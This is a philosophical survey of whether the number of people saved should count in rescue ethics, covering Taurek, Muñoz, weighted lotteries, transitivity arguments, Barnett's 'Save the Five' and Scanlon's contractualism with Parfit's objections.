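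Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman don't need a neutral measure, because they start from a duty to rescue people equally. Muñoz objects that people can matter equally without such a duty. The duty might even be more extreme than Taurek's view. If we could give half shares of something to 100 people or full shares to 99 of them, Taurek would let us give everyone half, but a duty to spread the good as widely as possible seems to require it.

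### Anonymity and responsiveness

Parfit argued that each person counts for one, and that this is why more count for more. Taurek thought that always saving the larger group was like saving people in order of IQ. Muñoz thinks that neither appeal to equality works, because both sides run together two conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual votes into collective decisions:

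- **Anonymity:** swapping which person has which preference never changes the result, so nobody counts for more than anybody else.
- **Responsiveness:** if there is a tie and one person's preference shifts towards an option while everyone else's stays the same, that option wins.

Suppose we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each "votes" to be saved. Majority rule is anonymous and responsive, and it favours Bob and Cait. Under unanimity rule, an option wins only if everyone prefers it. This is also anonymous, since everyone has the same veto, but it isn't responsive. If David is on one side and 51 people are on the other, neither option wins, and that doesn't change if one of the 51 joins David. Taurek's view about which rescues are permissible resembles unanimity rule, because a single person on the other side is enough to remove any obligation to save a group.

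Muñoz concludes that "each counts for one" expresses anonymity, which doesn't entail responsiveness. A two-thirds majority rule isn't responsive either, but we don't usually think it treats voters unequally. Taurek's comparison with IQ fails for a similar reason, since majority rule counts votes without regard to who cast them.

The coin toss, the weighted lottery and the rule of saving the larger group are all anonymous. If David swaps places with one of the five, each place keeps the same chance of being saved. The three procedures differ in responsiveness. Suppose there is one person on each side, and a second person is added to one side. The coin still gives each side a 1/2 chance, so it isn't responsive. The rule of saving the larger group now favours the pair, so it is responsive. The weighted lottery raises the pair's chance to 2/3 but doesn't guarantee that the pair will be chosen,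 so it is responsive only if we apply the condition to chances.

In another way, the weighted lottery is the most sensitive of the three. Adams notes that if we are saving three people rather than one and a second person joins the smaller group, we still save the three under the rule of saving the larger group. The weighted lottery, however, raises the smaller group's chance from 1/4 to 2/5.

Frances Kamm and Scanlon think we fail to take someone properly into account if their presence can't break a tie, and the tiebreaker argument for saving more people builds on this idea. Muñoz replies on Taurek's behalf that unanimity rule gives people more of another kind of power, since anyone can turn a defeat into a tie. This seems right as a point about equality, but responsiveness may still be true for other reasons, and Muñoz finds it plausible. Equality in this sense also doesn't specifically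 support tossing a coin. A tie permits us to save either group, and we need a further argument, such as Broome's, to show that we should toss a coin to decide.

### One against a million

The weighted lottery looks like a good compromise when the choice is between saving one person and saving five. When the choice is between one and a million, the one has a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of winning, and if that person wins, the rescuer must let a million people die. Lawlor thinks this would be the wrong result, and that we could have avoided it by saving the million without a lottery. Reich (2022), in *Is Saving More Lives Always Better?*, defends the lottery even here, arguing that this result is very unlikely and that fairness justifies the risk.

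With one person against n, the weighted lottery saves on average (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer lives than always saving the larger group, which is less than one life however large n is. When n is a million, a coin toss would save about half a million fewer. But Lawlor's objection doesn't depend on averages. If the one person wins the draw, the rescuer can still save the million, who need help as much as they did before, and it is hard to believe that a piece of paper from a hat is a good enough reason to leave them.

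Hirose called the lottery deceptive in such cases, because it seems to offer the lone person a real chance when that chance is hardly worth having. Reich replies that the lottery is realistic, since equal consideration doesn't guarantee anyone a good chance. A related complaint is that the lottery risks lives for the sake of a ritual. This complaint is especially damaging if, as Wasserman thinks, lotteries express people's equal status but don't make a distribution any fairer, because there are safer ways to show respect for one person than putting a million others at risk.

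Lazenby argues that giving someone a chance is more than a symbolic act, because the person receives something even if they lose. If we hand out goods repeatedly, the fact that one person has already had a chance and lost seems to be a reason to give the next chance to somebody else. This makes sense if the first person's chance was itself something they received.

But any chance we give David has to come from the others. The weighted lottery gives him 1/6 and takes 1/6 from each of the five, so the choice of whether to hold it already sets one person against five others with equal stakes. If numbers count in that conflict, the five should win and there should be no lottery. If numbers don't count, it is unclear why the size of a group should affect its odds. Timmermann's answer, which is the best one, is that the odds simply result from giving each person a ticket.

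Adams's main objection also favours Timmermann's version. John sees one person on a rock and two on another. He holds a lottery with odds of 1/3 and 2/3, the first rock wins, and he starts swimming towards it. Then he notices a third person on the second rock, so he holds a new lottery with odds of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins. Finally he notices one more person on each rock. The numbers are now two against four, so the odds in his original lottery were right after all. If all that matters is that the odds were right, he has to turn round and save the two because one person was added to each side. Adams thinks this fails to treat the two newcomers as equals. Timmermann can avoid the problem by requiring another draw, since the newcomers were not included in either of the earlier ones.

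### Lawlor's mixed view

Lawlor thinks that saving more people and giving everyone a chance both have value, and that either can outweigh the other. Many people find it a real dilemma whether to save one person or two, but nobody hesitates between saving one and saving a million. If only equal chances mattered, we should toss a coin just as readily in both cases, and if only numbers mattered, the duty to save the two should be as obvious as the duty to save the million.

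People who think only the number of lives matters could reply that a mistake is much worse when a million lives are at stake, but this doesn't explain Lawlor's other comparison, between one against two and 1,000,000 against 1,000,001. In both cases the larger group has one extra person and tossing a coin loses half a life on average, yet a coin toss seems much more reasonable in the second. Lawlor's explanation is that we are weighing the extra life against giving some chance to one person in the first case and to a million people in the second.

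This fits the intuition well, but someone who rejects totals can't accept it, because it multiplies the value of having a chance by the number of people who get one. The value also can't lie in the amount of chance people have, because tossing a coin instead of saving the larger group gives a million people half a chance of living and takes half a chance away from 1,000,001. So it must be especially bad to leave someone with no chance at all.

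Chances can also matter even if we don't add up benefits across people. In one of Kamm's cases, we can save one person's life, or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. *How to count sore throats* defends tossing a coin, because otherwise the first person would have to give up a fair 50% chance of living, and no number of sore throats can outweigh that. When we can save either one person or two, however, the extra person's life is also at stake. If we save the two without tossing a coin, the one loses a 50% chance of living and the extra person gains just as much, so the one can't complain that we let something trivial decide the matter.

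## Whether refusing to count numbers is consistent

Taurek thinks that saving two people is no better than saving a third, but he agrees that it is better to save two people than to save only one of those two. Several critics have argued that he can't hold both views. Suppose a rescuer has one dose of a drug. Betty needs the whole dose to live, while Aaron and Alex need only half each. The rescuer can save Aaron and Alex, save Betty, or save Aaron alone and waste the other half. The critics' argument, as Muñoz sets it out, goes as follows:

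1. Saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, since each rescue spares one person the same loss.
2. Saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex, since numbers don't count.
3. So if "at least as good as" is transitive, saving Aaron alone is at least as good as saving Aaron and Alex.
4. But by the Pareto principle, saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, since it is better for Alex and worse for no one.

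The last two lines contradict each other. Taurek's article doesn't discuss the Pareto principle, but Frances Kamm reports that he accepted it in conversation. Anyone who rejected it here would have to be indifferent to whether Alex lives. So if the first two steps are right, the sceptic has to give up transitivity.

Kamm uses similar steps to argue that we should save the larger group. Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron, and saving Aaron is exactly as good as saving Betty, so saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Betty. Muñoz compares this to reasoning about height: if Fred and Gina are equally tall and Helen is taller than Fred, then Helen is taller than Gina. The argument doesn't add lives together, so if it worked, even people who reject such adding would have a reason to prefer the larger group.

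### Needless deaths

Weyma Lübbe defends Taurek by denying the first step. A rescuer who saves only Aaron throws away the half-dose that Alex needs, while a rescuer who saves Betty has nothing left to give Alex. Lübbe thinks that letting Alex die needlessly makes saving Aaron alone worse than saving Betty. The sceptic can then rank saving Betty equal to saving the pair, and both above saving Aaron alone, which is a transitive ranking. Otsuka and others have defended Taurek in the same way.

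Muñoz doubts that a needless death is any worse than another death. Suppose Aaron and 99 others each need 1% of the drug, while Betty still needs all of it. A rescuer who saves 99 of the hundred and wastes the last 1% lets two people die, one of them needlessly, while a rescuer who saves Betty lets a hundred die, none of them needlessly. On Lübbe's view the first rescuer does worse. Muñoz agrees that wasting the last 1% is wrong, but only because the rescuer could have saved the whole hundred, and it doesn't follow that saving 99 people is worse than saving Betty. A sceptic may not be bothered by the difference between two deaths and a hundred. But Taurek also has to ask for whom a needless death is worse, and it seems to be worse for no one, since Alex loses the same thing whether or not anyone could have prevented the death.

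Even if needless deaths are worse, Lübbe's defence fails in a case with five options. Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the drug, while Betty and Boris each need half.

| Option | Who lives | Who dies needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | Aaron, Alex, Alice | nobody |
| A2 | Aaron, Alex | Alice |
| A1 | Aaron | Alex, Alice |
| B2 | Betty, Boris | nobody |
| B1 | Betty | Boris |

A1, A2 and B1 all involve a needless death, so the sceptic can't rank A1 below B1 on that ground. The sceptic also can't object that A1 involves two needless deaths and B1 only one, because that would be counting. So the original problem returns. A1 is as good as B1, and B1 is as good as A2, but A2 is better than A1 because it is better for Alex and worse for no one.

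This case concerns how to rank three options that are all wrong. A rescuer who wants to act rightly will choose A3 or B2, and Lübbe can still explain why. So sceptics can say what the rescuer may do, even though they can't rank every option transitively.

### One dimension for each person

It is hard to see how transitivity could fail if a better option is simply one with more goodness in it. If each option has a fixed score, and the better of two options is the one with the higher score, then transitivity follows from how numbers are ordered. When one number is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, the first is at least as large as the third.

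Alex Friedman's solution is to let an option's score depend on what we compare it with. Saving Aaron alone might score 1 when compared with saving both Aaron and Alex, which scores 2, but saving Aaron and saving Betty might each score 2 when compared with each other. Muñoz thinks this fits Taurek's view poorly, because options with the same score seem interchangeable, like a ten-dollar bill and two fives. Taurek thinks that what Aaron would lose is different from what Betty would lose, and that neither loss can substitute for the other.

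Muñoz therefore gives each option a list of scores, one for each person, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. In the order Aaron, Alex, Betty, the three original options are:

- saving Aaron and Alex: (1, 1, 0)
- saving Aaron alone: (1, 0, 0)
- saving Betty: (0, 0, 1)

One option is better than another if and only if it has a higher score for someone and a lower score for no one. If neither is better, they count as equally good. So (1, 1, 0) is better than (1, 0, 0), but neither is better or worse than (0, 0, 1). These are exactly the sceptic's verdicts, and the scores stay fixed. The result depends on this rule as well as the lists, since someone who added up each list would get 2, 1 and 1, and would save the pair.

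A simpler method gives the same verdicts for three options but not for five. It assigns each option a range of values and calls one option better when its whole range lies above the other's. Among the five options, A2 is better than A1, and B2 is better than B1. If A2's range starts at least as high as B2's, it lies wholly above B1's. If A2's range starts lower than B2's, then B2's range lies wholly above A1's. Either way, one of the larger groups is better than an option on the other side, which the sceptic denies.

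Scoring people separately also lets the sceptic reply to Kamm that saving Aaron and saving Betty are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. We can't swap one for the other in every comparison, whereas we can swap two people of the same height whenever we compare heights. Muñoz points out that Kamm and Parfit themselves think of different people's lives in roughly this way.

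### What it costs to give up transitivity

Many people already accept failures of transitivity like this one outside ethics. Suppose you can have coffee or tea, and neither is better overall. A slightly nicer coffee would be better than the original coffee, which is no worse than the tea, but it may still not be better than the tea.

The sceptic's failure of transitivity is also mild. Under the rule that scores people separately, "better than" is still transitive, and only "as good as" fails. There are no cycles, so a rescuer with a limited number of options always has at least one that nothing beats. (Otsuka's case of three pills and four paralysed people does produce a cycle, but only for sceptics who also think that a larger loss to one person always comes before a smaller loss to another, which Taurek denies.)

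The sceptic still risks a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave someone worse off than if they had never traded. A rescuer who is about to save Aaron and Alex could switch to saving Betty, since on the sceptic's view that is as good, and then switch to saving Aaron alone, since that is as good as saving Betty, leaving Alex to die with no benefit to anyone else. The sceptic can avoid this by refusing to end up with an option worse than one they have already turned down, but they then have to remember what they turned down, which someone with a transitive ranking need not do.

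The bigger problem is how far Taurek takes the idea. If we kept improving the coffee, it would eventually be better than the tea. But saving Aaron and 99 others is a vast improvement on saving Aaron alone, and Taurek still doesn't think it better than saving Betty. Muñoz suggests a moderate version, "Taurek Lite", on which an option is also better if its total is higher by more than some fixed margin. With a margin of ten, we would have to save a hundred people rather than one, but not five rather than one. This is much easier to believe, but it requires adding up lives, so it is no use to anyone who became a sceptic because they doubted that lives add up.

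### The drug and the herb

Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004), tests what sceptics would tell a rescuer to do. Three people, A, B and C, will die without treatment, and a rescuer has enough of a drug to save any one of them. The rescuer is about to save A when they discover a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two. It would now be wrong to save A alone, because also saving B or C would be better for that person and worse for no one. Saving only B or only C would be wrong for the same reason. So the rescuer has to save two people, and it doesn't matter which two.

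Now suppose the rescuer can no longer save A and B together, or A and C together, but can still save B and C together, or any one person alone. Usually, if we have to do one of several things and all but one become impossible, we have to do the one that is left. For example, someone with a credit card must either clear the balance by the end of the month or pay interest, so if they can't clear the balance, they must pay interest. Similarly, it seems that the rescuer must now save B and C rather than A, which is the sort of duty that sceptics deny.

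Otsuka thinks the sceptic has a good answer. Saving A alone was wrong only because the rescuer could have saved A together with someone else. Once that is impossible, the objection no longer applies, and the rescuer may save either A or the other two. The credit card case is different because the reason not to ignore the bill doesn't depend on whether we can clear the balance.

This answer breaks the plausible rule that if we must prefer x to y when certain options are available, we must still prefer x to y when some of the other options are removed. The rescuer must prefer saving B and C to saving A alone when all three pairs are available, but not when the other two pairs are gone. Otsuka compares the rule to a principle that the economist Amartya Sen calls basic contraction consistency, under which an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains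 it.

If "chosen" means "permissible", the sceptic obeys Sen's rule, since saving B and C is permissible both before and after the other pairs disappear. As Muñoz says, Taurek can keep this rule and need only give up a less attractive one, that adding options can't make just one of two permissible options wrong. The sceptic breaks this second rule because, when the only pair is B and C, the rescuer may save either A or that pair, but adding the other pairs makes it wrong to save A alone.

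Many of Taurek's opponents, including Parfit, break that second rule too. Suppose a child is in a burning building. We may stay outside, because going in is so dangerous, or we may go in and save the child. If there is a second child whom we could save at no extra risk, it becomes wrong to save only one, but we may still stay outside. Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, describes defenders of limited aggregation who similarly say that a third option can change how we should choose between two others.

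### Save the Five

In *Save the Five*, Zach Barnett tries to persuade sceptics with a premise they already accept, that we should make a person more likely to survive whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. In his example, six people are numbered 1 to 6. Somebody rolled a die yesterday, and the person whose number came up will go to a small island while the other five go to a big one. We don't know the result, and we can send a rescue ship to only one island. Each person has a 5/6 chance of survival if we choose the big island and a 1/6 chance if we choose the small one.

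A sceptic might say that numbers don't settle even this case. Barnett replies by considering person 1 alone. One button saves this person only if the die came up 1, and another saves them only if it didn't. Clearly we should press the second. Now suppose there is such a pair for each of the six people, and each button affects only that person. If we press the better button for everyone, we save the same five people as we would by sending the ship to the big island.

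To show that the argument does not require six successive choices, Barnett combines them into one choice among all 64 combinations of buttons. If a combination gives anyone the worse button, we can raise that person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6 without affecting anyone else. This rules out every combination except the one that saves the five.

The sceptic might prefer to press the worse button for person 1 and the better one for everyone else. This would save all six people if the die came up 1, but only four otherwise. Some contractualists would favour it because saving the five is certain to leave one person with a complaint. Barnett objects that this choice would greatly reduce person 1's chance of living merely to link their fate to other people's.

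Alternatively, the sceptic could agree that we must save the five when there are 64 options, but deny it when we can only send the ship to one island or the other. Barnett says this would violate contraction consistency, which here means that if we must choose an option from a larger set, we must still choose it when only one alternative remains. This is much harder to excuse than the sceptic's answer about the herb. There, the options that disappeared had made it wrong to save A alone. But sending the ship to the small island gives every person a worse chance than sending it to the big one, however many other options there are. Scoring people separately doesn't help the sceptic either, because if the scores are chances of survival, the big island has the higher score for all six.

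A more promising reply for the sceptic is to agree about this case and say that the verdict changes once we know who is where. Barnett (2021) gives an earlier version of the argument in a blog post also called *Save the Five*, and asks whether it could matter that the die has already landed, even if nobody has seen it. If it did matter and the die landed at midnight, we would have to send the ship to the big island at 11:59 but could toss a coin at 12:01, despite having learned nothing in between. So the sceptic should say that the difference lies in what we know.

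But it is hard to say what we would need to know. We could decide to call whoever is on the small island "Sam", but this wouldn't change what we should do. Suppose we then learn that Sam comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. This is a real discovery, but it seems far too trivial to cancel a duty to save five people. Learning Sam's full name or social security number doesn't seem to be enough either.

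Muñoz, commenting on the post, replied that the same problem arises for choices between careers. An extra five dollars a week should decide between two jobs if all we know is that they are jobs, but it may not if we know that one is a rewarding career in the arts and the other a lucrative career in business. Nobody can say exactly how much we have to learn before the five dollars stops being decisive. Barnett answered that a social security number is irrelevant, rather than slightly relevant, because it has nothing to do with the value of anyone's life. He thinks the sceptic's best reply is that we need to know rich details of the people's lives, an idea he takes from Caspar Hare.

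Pummer imagines that three people are drowning a mile to the west and one a mile to the east, and that we know nothing else when we send out a rescue team. Many donors to charity know just as little about the people they could help. In such cases we can justify saving more people by appealing to each person's own chance of survival, without adding up anyone's losses. Numbers scepticism was supposed to be a view about strangers, but it may then not apply to most of them.

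The argument is less decisive if the rescuer can see the people in danger. A lifeguard can point to the swimmer alone on a rock and say that this person will have no chance if the boat goes to the other five. Muñoz suggested that even eye contact might make a difference. Barnett admits that imagining the six faces makes Taurek's view more appealing, but he distrusts the feeling because people's appearance obviously shouldn't affect whom we save.

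## Scanlon's restriction to the objections of single people

Taurek refused to add up different people's losses because he doubted that there was any total to consider. Scanlon doesn't rely on this doubt. He accepts that one outcome can be impersonally worse than another, and that this can give us strong reasons to prevent the worse one. He keeps totals out of judgments of right and wrong by limiting the grounds on which people can object to a principle.

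### Reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, Scanlon calls an act wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it in the circumstances. The principles are general rules for behaviour, and people judge them as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". Another wording in the same book, which Ariella Reynolds read to Scanlon in an interview, adds that these people are looking for principles that others, "similarly motivated", could not reasonably reject. So someone who only wants the best deal for themselves isn't applying the test. The test depends on what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they do, so cruelty to a person who never complains is still wrong.

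In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that "reasonable" only means what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. Here, these are the person's own reasons for and against living under a principle, together with everyone else's reasons of the same kind. The word can also sound like moral praise, but reading it that way would make the test circular.

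People assess principles rather than single acts because a principle can affect them in ways that no single act does. One polluting act might cost me less than ten cents or shorten my life by less than a minute, but a principle that lets everyone pollute could do me serious harm. I also want to be confident that other people won't search my house, and I can only have that confidence if they accept a principle against it. Contractualists can therefore add up everything a principle does to one person over a lifetime, since the individualist restriction only stops them from adding up what it does to different people.

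### Personal and impersonal reasons

Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, distinguishes two limits on what people can say against a principle:

- Under the individualist restriction, they can appeal only to what the principle implies for themselves or for other single people. In Scanlon's words, all that matters is "individuals' reasons for objecting to that principle and alternatives to it".
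- Under the impersonalist restriction, they can't appeal to how good or bad an outcome is impersonally.

The impersonalist restriction excludes, for example, the thought that we shouldn't flood the Grand Canyon because it is valuable in itself. Scanlon also thinks we have reason to relieve the pain of animals and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault, but he doesn't count it as a failure in what we owe to each other.

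We could drop either restriction and keep the other. If we dropped only the individualist one, a million people with headaches could pool their objections, but nobody could object on behalf of the Grand Canyon. If we dropped only the impersonalist one, nobody could object on behalf of a group, but anyone could object that a principle would lead to more suffering in the world. That objection could rely on adding up suffering across people, so a contractualist who wants to exclude such totals has a reason to keep both restrictions.

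Parfit would drop both this restriction and Scanlon's ban on impersonal reasons. Scanlon defends the ban by saying that his test covers only the concern we owe to other individuals, which by definition excludes impersonal reasons. Parfit agrees that Scanlon can define a sense of "wrong" in this way. But Scanlon also wants failing the test to make an act blameworthy and unjustifiable to others, and a definition can't show that the badness of an outcome is irrelevant to whether an act is blameworthy or unjustifiable. Parfit thinks that admitting impersonal reasons would seldom change the verdict in practice, because what makes an outcome worse is usually its effects on people, who can object for themselves. The main exception he sees is policies that affect which people will exist.

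A personal reason doesn't have to be about well-being. Suppose the grass in a park will survive if at least 90% of people keep off it, and a principle lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if I am excluded, I could reject this principle even if the alternative I prefer would keep everyone off. I can't walk on the grass either way, but my objection is still personal because the principle treats my race as a good reason to give me less.

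Contractualists let people object that a principle is unfair, but not that it permits wrong acts. If they allowed the second objection, we would have to know which acts are wrong before we could apply the test. They see wrongness as the verdict we reach after comparing everyone's objections, not as something that happens to a person, so nobody can use it as an objection. In the park example, I can object specifically that the principle gives weight to race. Scanlon applies the same rule to rights. He says it would defeat the purpose of the theory to argue that people may keep their organs because they have a right to them, since the theory is meant to explain why we should respect such rights.

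The restriction is less strict than it looks because it allows objections of this kind. Someone in a large group might object that a principle gives them no weight, and the tiebreaker argument uses this complaint to argue for a duty to save more people.

### Jones and the football match

Scanlon's main example is Jones, who is working in the transmitter room of a television station when equipment falls on his arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has another hour to run, and his injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones now, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching.

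Jones can object to a principle that lets us wait to free him, because it would leave him in severe pain for an hour. A viewer can object to a principle that requires us to free him immediately, because it would make them miss fifteen minutes of football. No viewer would miss more than that, so a larger audience only means that more people have the same weak objection. Any viewer who compares this loss with Jones's has to withdraw the objection, and then no one could reasonably reject the principle that requires us to free him. According to Scanlon, the sum of the viewers' enjoyment does not help justify what happens to Jones, because no individual enjoys that sum.

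Suikkanen (2004) makes this point in *What We Owe to Many* by considering what someone could say to Jones. A viewer can tell him how disappointing it would be to miss part of the match, but nobody can tell him the same about losing the combined pleasure of billions, because nobody would experience that loss. Suikkanen takes contractualists to deny that there is any impartial point of view from which we could add up everyone's pleasure, but the argument doesn't need so strong a claim. As Parfit said in reply to Taurek, there can be a total amount of suffering even if no one feels all of it. Scanlon only needs to claim that we must justify our acts to people one at a time, and that a total is not a person who could ask for a justification.

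Scanlon has kept his verdict on such cases, but he now thinks it was a mistake to explain it by banning aggregation altogether. He notes that the television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it. So we should ask whether Jones's pain is a good enough reason to disappoint them, just as we might ask whether someone's urgent need is a good enough reason to break a promise. It clearly is, so the company no longer owes viewers the broadcast, and there are no obligations left to add up. Scanlon thinks the same is true if nobody has promised the viewers anything, because we don't have to take a stranger's momentary enjoyment into account when someone else is in great pain.

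The company should schedule routine maintenance for a time when few people are watching. The new explanation accounts for why the number of viewers matters to that decision, which would be puzzling under a complete ban. But we now need a moral judgment about which interests count in which decisions before we can compare objections, and Scanlon admits that this makes the theory less explanatory.

### Parfit's cases

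Parfit agrees that we shouldn't leave Jones in pain, but he thinks the individualist restriction gives the wrong reason. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compares cases in which we can give a large benefit to one person, Blue, or a much smaller benefit to each of many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three of them:

| Case | If we do nothing | If we give Blue the large benefit | If we give the smaller benefits |
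|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Blue has 100 days of pain, the others 10 each | Blue has none, the others 10 each | Blue has 100, the others none |
| Four | Everyone has 100 days of pain | Blue has none, the others 100 each | Everyone has 90 |
| Six | Everyone dies at 30 | Blue lives to 70, the others die at 30 | Everyone lives to 35 |

In Case Three, a utilitarian would treat the others if there were more than ten of them. Most people would treat Blue, and some would do so however many others there were. The individualist restriction supports this last group, since Blue can object to 100 days of pain and nobody else can object to more than 10 days.

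In Case Four, Blue can object that sharing the treatment would mean 90 more days of pain for Blue, while each of the others can object to only 10 more days. In Case Six, Blue could lose 35 years of life and each of the others could lose five. So the restriction implies that we should favour Blue in both cases, even if there are a million others. In Case Six, those million people would lose five million years of life between them so that Blue could live to 70. Parfit thinks this verdict is clearly false, and that seems right.

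Blue's objection is ten times as large as anyone else's in Case Three and nine times as large in Case Four. This difference is much too small to explain why we favour Blue in Case Three and the others in Case Four. Our judgement changes because the others are far better off than Blue in Case Three but just as badly off in Case Four. Parfit concludes that even when the restriction gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason.

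### Priority to the worse off

Parfit thinks utilitarians are right that numbers count, but wrong that it doesn't matter how benefits and burdens are distributed. He proposes instead that people have stronger claims, and stronger grounds for rejecting a principle, the worse off they are.

In another pair of Parfit's cases, Jack will die at 30 unless we give him 40 more years. If the others will live to 70 anyway, Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we should help Jack rather than give five more years to each of eight, twelve or even twenty of them. But if everyone will die at 30, he thinks it better to give five more years each to Jack and as few as six others. Those seven people would gain only 35 years in total, so Parfit isn't just adding up years.

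A simple formula gives both results. Suppose the moral value of living to a certain age is the square root of that age, so that an extra year matters less the longer someone would live without it. Letting Jack live to 70 instead of 30 is then worth about 2.89, and letting someone else live to 75 instead of 70 is worth about 0.29, so it takes ten others to outweigh Jack. If everyone would otherwise die at 30, Jack loses about 2.45 by living to 35 instead of 70, and each of the others gains about 0.44 by living to 35 instead of 30, so six others are enough. If we added up the years instead, it would take more than eight others to outweigh Jack in the first case and more than seven in the second. Parfit doesn't propose this formula, but it shows how someone can give priority to the worse off and still add up benefits.

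Parfit had already made a similar diagnosis in *Innumerate Ethics*, crediting the idea to James Griffin. Suppose we can save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save many blind people from getting arthritis. Going blind is a much greater harm than getting arthritis, so if we should always prevent the much greater harm, we should help the one. But anyone we don't help will end up both blind and arthritic, so the one would be no worse off than each of the many. Parfit says that if we would help the many here, we believe that preventing one person's much greater harm comes first only when that person would also be the worst off.

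This is a good argument against looking only at the size of people's losses, but it doesn't show that priority to the worse off can explain everything the restriction was supposed to explain. In the 1978 article, Parfit says we should consider whole lives, including past pain, when we ask who is worst off. Suppose Jones has had a much happier life than most of the viewers, and this will still be true after an hour of electric shocks. Priority to the worse off then favours the viewers, yet we should still free him. We could look only at how much pain people are in now, but this would conflict with Parfit's view that those who have already suffered more have a stronger claim to relief.

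If being worse off multiplies the strength of Jones's claim by a finite amount, enough viewers will outweigh him, just as ten people outweigh Jack in the example above. We could avoid this by giving the worst-off person absolute priority, but then we would have to give that person a trivial benefit rather than an enormous one to somebody slightly better off. So Parfit's view explains why we treat Blue in Case Three when there are a moderate number of others, but not why we should free Jones however many people are watching.

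### Replies to Parfit

Contractualists could accept that we should favour Blue in all three cases, but this is hard to accept in Case Six. They could instead keep the restriction and let the strength of a person's objection depend on how badly off that person would be, which is still a personal reason because it is a fact about one person's life. Scanlon said in 1998 that someone in severe pain has a stronger claim to relief than someone in mild pain, even if we could do more for the person in mild pain. He is still inclined to agree with Parfit about this.

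But a moderate degree of priority isn't enough to change the result in Case Six if we compare people one at a time. Blue could lose 35 years, by dying at 35 instead of 70, while each of the others could lose only five, by dying at 30 instead of 35. Priority would have to be extreme for five years to count for more than 35, and then Blue would lose even to one other person. We would have to give two people five more years each rather than give one of them forty. Parfit's verdict is plausible because there are many others, so their number has to count in some way.

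Parfit would let each of the others appeal to the total benefit and speak on behalf of the group. Suikkanen would rather keep to personal objections. He argues that people are wronged by a failure of respect in how an agent reasons, which they can experience as a "second-order evil" on top of the harm itself. This gives people more to object to, but it doesn't obviously help the others in Case Six. They can complain that we overlooked them if we favour Blue, but Blue can make the same complaint if we favour the others. To show that only the others would have a good complaint, we need a further reason to think that ignoring their numbers is disrespectful.

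In his revised view, Scanlon still holds that only a single person's own reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle, but he no longer thinks that this person should consider only the strongest reason on the other side. A father deciding whether to stay late at work may have two reasons to go home: his wife wants help, and his daughter wants him to hear her practise. Together, these may be enough to make him leave, even if neither would be enough alone. Similarly, someone who wants to reject a principle has to consider the reasons of everyone the rejection would harm, and these reasons can add up.

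In Case Six, this would mean that Blue couldn't reject a principle that gives everyone five more years just by comparing 35 years with five. Blue would also have to consider that a million people would each lose five years if the principle were rejected. But Scanlon's argument as it stands applies only when everyone has the same amount at stake. To extend it to Case Six, he would need to say how many losses of five years can counterbalance a loss of 35, and he says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this.

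Taurek would still object to the comparison with the father, who presumably cares about his wife and daughter and has reasons of his own to please them both. On Taurek's view, a stranger's lesser pain gives you no such reason to suffer a greater one, however many strangers there are. Scanlon replies that contractualism requires a person to take everyone's reasons into account, and that someone who looks only at the strongest opposing reason doesn't do this. This is a good reply to someone who already accepts contractualism, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks we take people into account by comparing ourselves with each of them in turn.

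### Whether dropping the restriction asks too much

Some contractualists defend the restriction by arguing that the theory would otherwise be as demanding as utilitarianism. If enough people could pool their objections, they could require me to give up my leg to cure their headaches. Under the restriction, I compare my loss with one person's headache at a time, so I can keep my leg.

But the restriction gives much less protection when other people's needs are serious. Scanlon accepts that we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice, and we may often be able to. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that contractualists should go further and require great sacrifices, such as giving most of our income to aid agencies. Someone facing an agonising death has a stronger objection to a principle that lets me keep my money than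 I have to one that makes me give it away. Ashford's argument compares only two people, so the restriction doesn't rule it out.

Parfit raises the same problem with a case in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. Most people think Grey may refuse, but Parfit argues that Scanlon's view implies otherwise, because White would lose much more if Grey refused than Grey would lose by giving the organ.

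Scanlon replies that we should consider what it would be like to live under a principle that made people give up their organs whenever someone else would benefit more. Everyone might gain an organ, but would also risk losing one. White couldn't count on many more years of life, because White would have to pass the organ on as soon as someone else needed it more. Scanlon thinks that White's reason to want such a principle is therefore too weak to outweigh everyone's reason to want secure possession of their own bodies. He doesn't think this argument excuses someone who walks past a drowning child, since a duty to rescue people from ponds doesn't make being rescued any less valuable, and the burden on the rescuer is usually small.

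This reply relies on people's interest in security, so contractualists can use it whether or not they let numbers count. They would still have to accept some additional demands if they dropped the restriction, because a person's interest in security might outweigh one other person's need but not a thousand people's. Scanlon is less worried about this than he used to be. He now thinks contractualism's tendency to be demanding may be a strength, since many people feel they owe famine victims more help than they give.

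Parfit also denies that contractualists need the restriction in order to offer a clear alternative to utilitarianism, since they can care about how benefits are distributed without it. But in *Responses*, Parfit (2017) claims that Scanlon's theory, suitably revised, would support rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. Contractualists who think that morality is about what we can justify to each person may not be reassured by this.

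## Choosing by the strongest individual complaint

The individualist restriction limits the grounds on which people can object, but it doesn't settle what to do when every option gives someone grounds to object. Contractualists usually say that the strongest objection should decide. There are at least three ways to apply this idea, which lead to the same choice in simple rescue cases but can lead to different choices when there are more than two options.

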